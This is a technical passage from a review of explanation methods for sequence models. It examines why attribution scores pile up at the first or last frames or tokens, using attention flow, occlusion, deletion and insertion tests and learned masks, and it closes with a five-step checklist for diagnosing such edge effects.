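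The CrossScaleNet researchers compared the attention maps of four forecasting networks by eye. PatchTST roughly found both recent and distant signals, while iTransformer found neither. The Temporal Fusion Transformer had the most trouble with two of the datasets that emphasise recent values, so its errors don't look like a simple recency bias. The researchers judged their own network the best, although it did not always pick out the exact steps. Without a localisation score, it is hard to know how large these differences are.

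Forecast errors matter here for the same reason accuracy did with the boxes. CrossScaleNet's mean squared error was between 0.01 and 0.02 on three of the datasets with recent signals, and between 0.26 and 0.28 on three with old signals. The datasets differ in other ways, so the errors are not strictly comparable, but the network may have learned the old signals less well. If so, a blurred attention map would be accurate.

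### An answer planted in a prompt

With language models, researchers can plant a fact in the prompt. Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, wrote prompts with records such as "river: M" among filler text and asked the model for the value of one key. They used a task only if the model answered at least 16 of 20 trial prompts correctly. This check avoids the main weakness of the box experiments.

One of the methods they tested was attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced together with rollout. It treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and scores a token by the maximum flow from it to the position where the model answers. In the Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked the tested tokens exactly from earliest to latest in 383 of 384 prompts. Such a ranking doesn't depend on where the answer is, so it can identify the right record only by luck.

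The cause is again the number of routes. If every link has the same capacity $c$ and there are at least two layers, the maximum flow from token $s$ to the answer position $t$ is $c(t-s+1)$, so it grows with distance. When Jin and colleagues replaced a tested token with another of the same kind, the effect on the model's answer was nearly independent of the token's position, so the edge effect in this case came from the attribution method.

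Their own method, RIFT, scores a token by its single shortest route instead of adding up all of them, so early tokens gain no advantage from having many weak routes. A link of strength $c$ has length $1/c$, so one weak link makes a whole route long. RIFT's scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of replacing tokens.

### Annotated steps in real videos

People can mark when something happens in an ordinary video, though they can't plant the only useful frame. COIN's instructional videos have start and end times for each step of a task. Trędowicz and colleagues checked whether the frame with the highest relevance in each of 300 clips fell inside the annotated step, and measured how much of the positive relevance fell inside it. The figures are percentages for the tiny, small and medium VideoMamba models, in that order.

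| Method | Peak inside the step | Relevance inside the step |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 50, 44, 52 | 50, 50, 50 |
| Layer-CAM | 37, 18, 20 | 45, 34, 38 |
| Integrated gradients | 47, 46, 49 | 50, 50, 50 |
| MambaLRP | 50, 47, 47 | 57, 55, 56 |
| READ | 59, 53, 58 | 61, 60, 60 |

The annotated steps cover about half of the frames, so chance is about 50 per cent in both columns. With 300 clips, a result near 50 per cent has a standard error of 2.9 points. READ's peaks are therefore clearly better than chance for the tiny and medium models but not for the small one. MambaLRP's peaks are no better than chance, although it puts somewhat more than half of its relevance inside the step.

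Layer-CAM does much worse than random scores, mostly because of its bias toward frame 0. A control that gives every frame the same score has its "peak" inside the step in only 7.3 per cent of clips. Software usually breaks ties by taking the first entry, so 7.3 per cent is probably how often frame 0 lies inside a step.

With the small model, Layer-CAM peaks at frame 0 in 72 per cent of clips. If those peaks are right 7.3 per cent of the time and the others half of the time, Layer-CAM should be right in 19 per cent of clips overall, close to the measured 18. The same calculation gives 21 per cent for the medium model, which scored 20, and 43 per cent for the tiny model, which scored 37. Peaks at frame 0 therefore explain only part of the tiny model's shortfall.

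Frame 0 is rarely inside a step, which also makes READ's lead harder to interpret. Frames further in must be inside a step more often than average. READ's correction for position moves its peaks away from the opening, and any method that does this will score higher, even if it ignores the content of the clip. A useful control would pick the same well-placed frame in every clip. If that control also reached 59 per cent, READ's peaks would be no evidence that it had found the action.

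The annotations are also limited because they record when a person performed the step, not which frames the network used. VideoMamba only has to classify the task, such as opening a champagne bottle. If the bottle is already on the table before anybody touches it, the network may recognise the task from those earlier frames. The table would count relevance in those frames as a miss even if it were a faithful explanation.

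## Removing frames or tokens to check an attribution

Researchers can test which frames or tokens a network uses by removing some of them and running it again. If removing frame 1 changes the output more than removing frame 8, the network depends more on frame 1, regardless of their attribution scores. Removal tests are therefore the most direct way to check whether an edge effect comes from the model rather than the attribution method. They broadly support the gradient profiles of language models, but on VideoMamba they don't consistently favor the method with the flatter profile. However, researchers usually have to fill the gap left by a removed frame, and both the filler and the shape of the mask can produce their own edge effects.

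### Deletion, insertion and blank-out

A deletion test starts with the complete input and a ranking of its parts by relevance. It replaces the top-ranked part with filler, records the class probability, replaces the next part as well, and continues down the ranking. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly. An insertion test starts with nothing but filler and restores the parts in the same order, so a good ranking makes the probability rise quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, write the input after step $l$ as

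$$\tilde X^{(l)}=H^{(l)}\odot X+(1-H^{(l)})\odot\bar X$$

where $X$ is the video, $\bar X$ is the filler, and $H^{(l)}$ is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for the rest. The score is the average probability over all steps.

Suppose four frames add 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 to the class probability, and a method ranks them correctly as 1, 4, 2, 3. Deletion leaves probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 after the first three steps, an average of 0.27. Insertion gives 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, an average of 0.63. Insertion minus deletion is 0.37. The reverse ranking would score −0.37.

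Both tests use only the ranking of the frames by relevance. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.02 give the same ranking as the correct shares of 0.44, 0.11, 0.11 and 0.33, and therefore the same score. The tests can confirm that frame 1 should rank first, but not that its share is correct.

A blank-out test is a form of occlusion that removes one part at a time, so it needs no ranking and yields a profile directly. It works poorly when evidence is redundant. If a swimming pool is visible in all 16 frames and one frame is enough for the network to detect it, blanking any single frame does not change the output.

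### Blank-out profiles of language models

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, the later version of their work on residual connections, used blank-out to check their gradient profiles. They set the embedding of token $j$ to zero, left all positions and the causal mask unchanged, and measured the change in the raw score $z$ of the word $y$ that the model had originally predicted:

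$$b_j=\big|z_y(x)-z_y(x^{(-j)})\big|$$

These changes were averaged over many texts and converted to shares. Across ten models with 256-token windows, the blank-out and gradient profiles were 0.06 apart on average, ranging from 0.03 to 0.10. Turning one profile into the other would mean moving influence by about 15 tokens on average.

A distance of 0.06 is a close match, but it is better evidence about the broad shape than about the ends. Moving 6 per cent of all influence from the first token to the last would produce the same distance, and 6 per cent is about 15 times the share one token would have if influence were spread evenly.

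Rollout with measured mixing was again the best predictor, with a mean distance of 0.10 from the blank-out profiles, compared with 0.64 for rollout without residual connections and 0.63 for rollout with a fixed half. For some models, though, it matched the blank-out profiles less closely than the gradient profiles. The distance rose from 0.03 to 0.09 for Falcon-RW-7B and from 0.12 to 0.20 for Qwen2.5-72B.

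Results from blanking out the first token need extra care. Large models give this token an unusual state that attracts attention, and replacing its embedding with zeros may prevent that state from forming. Attention could then shift throughout the network, and the output could change a lot even if the token carried no useful information.

### Rescaling the attention branches

One can also intervene in the network instead of the input. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the output of every attention layer by a factor $\beta$ of 0.8 or 1.2 and left the residual connections alone. If $r_t$ is the state before attention and $a_t$ is the original attention update, the share of attention in layer $t$ becomes

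$$\lambda_t(\beta)=\frac{\lVert r_t+\beta a_t\rVert+\beta\lVert a_t\rVert-\lVert r_t\rVert}{2\lVert r_t+\beta a_t\rVert}$$

For an update a tenth as long as the state and at right angles to it, $\lambda_t$ is 0.052 in the unmodified network, 0.041 when $\beta$ is 0.8 and 0.063 when $\beta$ is 1.2. After 24 such layers, the last token keeps 28 per cent of its weight through the bypass alone in the unmodified network, 36 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.8 and 21 per cent when $\beta$ is 1.2. Weaker attention should therefore move influence towards the end of the text, and stronger attention towards the start.

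The predictions were computed from the unmodified models, and gradient profiles were then measured in the modified ones. The test used 1,024 texts for each of six models and compared the shares of influence on the first 26 and last 26 tokens. Testing two factors at both ends in each model gave 24 comparisons. All 24 changes went in the predicted direction, although the confidence intervals of four included zero.

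The 24 comparisons are not independent. If weaker attention moves influence towards the end in a given model, stronger attention will probably do the opposite, and influence gained at one end often comes from the other. The result is therefore closer to six successes out of six than to 24 out of 24, though even six out of six would have only a 1 in 64 probability of happening by chance.

The predicted sizes were much less accurate. In SmolLM3-3B with weaker attention, the share of the last 26 tokens rose by 0.9 percentage points, not the predicted 9.6. In BLOOM-7B1, it rose by 2.3 points, not the predicted 8.4. Herasimchyk and colleagues suggest that rescaling one layer also changes what later layers attend to, an effect their prediction leaves out. The intervention was otherwise mild, since the models kept their original top prediction for 83 to 94 per cent of the texts.

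The attribution method stayed the same throughout, so the shifts in the profile must come from the network. This is good evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections helps cause the edge effect, even if its contribution is smaller than the theory predicts.

### Is a flatter profile more faithful?

Trędowicz and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on VideoMamba. They ranked whole frames and replaced the removed ones with the clip's mean. The table gives insertion minus deletion for the small model.

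| Ranking | Something-Something | Kinetics | COIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 |
| Same score for every frame | −0.010 | −0.010 | −0.003 |
| Random scores | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 |

The test stops at 14 sixteenths of the frames, so on average insertion shows the network 7.5 sixteenths of the clip, while deletion leaves 8.5 sixteenths. This difference puts random scores slightly below zero.

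A flatter relevance profile is not necessarily more faithful. On Something-Something, MambaLRP scores higher than READ, although it peaks at frame 0 in 35.7 per cent of clips, compared with 6.7 per cent for READ. On COIN, READ scores higher. Across the three model sizes, READ has a lower first-frame count than MambaLRP in all nine combinations of dataset and model, but a higher temporal score in only four. Layer-CAM has by far the strongest bias toward frame 0, yet it scores slightly higher than integrated gradients on Something-Something.

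The scores depend on the order of all 16 frames, so they can't be used to tell whether MambaLRP is right about frame 0 itself. If the frames' contributions simply added up to a probability of 0.5 and frame 0 contributed nothing, ranking it first instead of last would lower the score by about 0.07. The share of clips in which MambaLRP ranks frame 0 first is 29 percentage points higher than for READ. Even if all those extra first-place rankings were wrong, they would lower its average score by only about 0.02, which a better ranking of the other frames could easily offset.

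READ's post-processing may partly explain its lower score on Something-Something. Without it, the score rises from 0.154 to 0.174, while on Kinetics it falls from 0.144 to 0.128. The post-processing corrects for position and includes a step that gives less weight to patches where the network's layers disagree. Weakening this step alone raised the temporal score on both datasets, so the position correction may not be what lowers the Something-Something score.

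The control that gives every frame the same score may show whether the network relies on the start of the clip. If the software breaks ties by frame number, insertion gives the network a block of frames from one end of the clip, and deletion leaves a block at the other end. The control's result differs from that of random scores by only about 0.015 on each dataset. Blocks from the two ends would then be almost equally useful to the network, which is hard to reconcile with a strong dependence on the opening frames.

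Trędowicz and colleagues also ran a version that drops the removed tokens, so it needs no filler. In a state-space model, dropping tokens changes the position effect under test. With the invented decay of 0.999 per token, in a full clip frame 15 has 5 per cent of frame 0's weight. If only these two frames remain, it has 82 per cent, because far fewer tokens separate it from the readout.

### How a sliding mask creates an edge effect

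Occlusion and other perturbation methods use removal to compute relevance itself. In *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks*, Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues (2022) slide a mask through the video in space and time, adapting its shape to the movement because a fixed box cannot follow complicated motion.

A simpler mask that hides four whole frames and moves one frame at a time has 13 positions in a clip of 16 frames. It covers the frames this many times:

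$$1,\ 2,\ 3,\ 4,\ 4,\ \dots,\ 4,\ 4,\ 3,\ 2,\ 1$$

If the class score drops by the same amount at every mask position, adding up the drops for each frame gives frame 1 a share of 1/52, or 0.019, and a middle frame a share of 0.077. The lower share at the edges comes entirely from the method. Dividing each frame's total by the number of times the mask covered it makes the profile flat.

If the mask can run past the ends of the clip, it covers every frame four times. This doesn't solve the problem, because the mask hides only one frame at its outermost position. If all frames contribute equally, the average drop is 2.5 times one frame's contribution for frame 1 and 4 times for a middle frame.

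Keeping the mask inside the clip and correcting for coverage still leaves the scores imprecise near the ends. If only frame 3 matters, frames 1, 2 and 3 all get the same score, because the mask can't hide frame 1 or 2 without also hiding frame 3. Software that reports the first of several equal maxima would then put the peak at frame 1.

Other designs can hide an edge effect. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) adapted six removal methods to video in *REVEX*. They point out that when regions follow objects through the whole clip, every frame receives the same relevance. A flat relevance profile from such a method therefore does not show that the network treats all positions alike.

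### What to put in place of a frame

Gaya-Morey and colleagues first tried filling the removed regions with a solid colour such as black, but the networks then could not identify the class whichever region was missing, which made every region look equally important. They switched to a blurred copy of the video and softened the edges of the mask, which keeps the input closer to the training data. They used the same blur in the deletion and insertion tests that compared the methods. This is consistent, but it may favour methods that computed their scores with that blur over methods such as Grad-CAM, which did not use it.

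A filler can also hide a real edge effect. For example, a filter might subtract the previous frame from the current one and set negative results to zero. On a still clip with zero padding, this filter responds only at frame 1. Replacing frame 1 with zeros moves the response to frame 2 and leaves the total unchanged, so frame 1 seems to have no influence. Replacing frame 8 with zeros adds an equal response at frame 9, which doubles the total. The test would therefore rank frame 8 above frame 1, although the filter originally responded only at the edge.

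In *Interpreting Video Features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues replace each masked frame with a copy of the one before it instead of a blank frame. This removes the movement but keeps a plausible picture. Frame 1 has no predecessor, so their procedure skips it and can never identify it as important.

### Learned masks and smoothness penalties

Mänttäri and colleagues don't slide their mask. They use gradient descent to find a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 per frame, that lowers the class score $F_c$ as much as possible while staying short and unbroken:

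$$\lambda_1\lVert m\rVert_1+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{TV}(m)+F_c$$

The first term penalises long masks. The second, the total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring frames. A mask over frames 7 to 10 has two such differences, at its start and end, while a mask over frames 13 to 16 has only one because the clip ends there. The second term therefore favours masks at either end of the clip. The search starts from a mask in the middle, which may bias the result towards the middle. Masks on Something-Something covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for a convolutional LSTM, but these lengths don't show which effect was stronger.

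A search without smoothing over time can also favour the edges. In *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, Li, Wang and colleagues used masks to find the smallest part of a video that preserves the prediction. Without smoothing, the masks tended to keep more of the first and last frames in R(2+1)D, a convolutional video network, and more of the early frames in a network that passes frame features to an LSTM. Smoothing raised the share of clips whose mask peaked inside the annotated action from 34 to 47 per cent in R(2+1)D and from 31 to 49 per cent in the LSTM network.

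Since the networks did not change, the improvement suggests that the edge preference came at least partly from the search. Li and colleagues warn that an unconstrained search can find adversarial masks, which exploit quirks of the network instead of showing the evidence it normally uses. But the preference for early frames may also be partly correct for the LSTM network, which averages its predictions over all time steps, so an early frame can affect every later prediction. The annotations mark only the action, so they can't show whether this preference is correct.

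Adversarial inputs also affect the tests. In the longer *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations* study, Li and colleagues found that different versions of deletion and insertion ranked the same attribution methods differently, and in some versions random maps scored better than real methods. They think deletion is to blame because it is more likely to produce adversarial inputs. To choose between tests, they measure how consistently each one ranks the methods across videos, giving more weight to videos where more methods score better than random maps.

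Consistency is useful but doesn't guarantee accuracy. If blanking frame 1 disrupted the network in every video, a deletion test would consistently favour methods that assign that frame the most relevance. Retraining the network on videos with missing frames would make the gaps familiar, but without frame 1 it may learn to rely on frame 2, so the test would no longer evaluate the original network.

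### Checking an edge-heavy profile

A reader who finds high relevance at the edges can narrow down the cause in five steps:

1. Average the relevance shares over several hundred windows that start at random points in their recordings. If the excess disappears, it came from the content of particular windows.
2. Compare at least two attribution methods that measure the same thing, since influence and contribution can differ without either being wrong. If only one method shows the edge effect, that method is the main suspect. If both do, the data or the network is a more likely source, though the methods may share a flaw.
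3. Run the same methods on an untrained copy of the network, and run the trained network on noise or on a single repeated frame. An edge effect in the untrained copy points to the architecture or the method. One that appears only after training has to do with what the network learned. If it persists without meaningful content, the events in the test clips can't be its only cause.
4. Move the window along the recording so that the same event passes from the edge to the middle. If the peak moves with the event, the data explain it. If the peak stays at the edge, it comes from the network or the method.
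5. Remove equal numbers of frames from the edge and the middle, using at least two kinds of filler, and compare the changes in the score of the predicted class. The shifted windows from step 4 are ideal for this, because the same frame is at the edge in one window and in the middle in another. If removal at the edge has the larger effect with every filler, the network really does depend more on that position. If the effects are equal, the attribution method probably overstates the edge, but redundant frames could hide a difference, so it is worth removing longer blocks as well. If the answer changes with the filler, the test can't decide.
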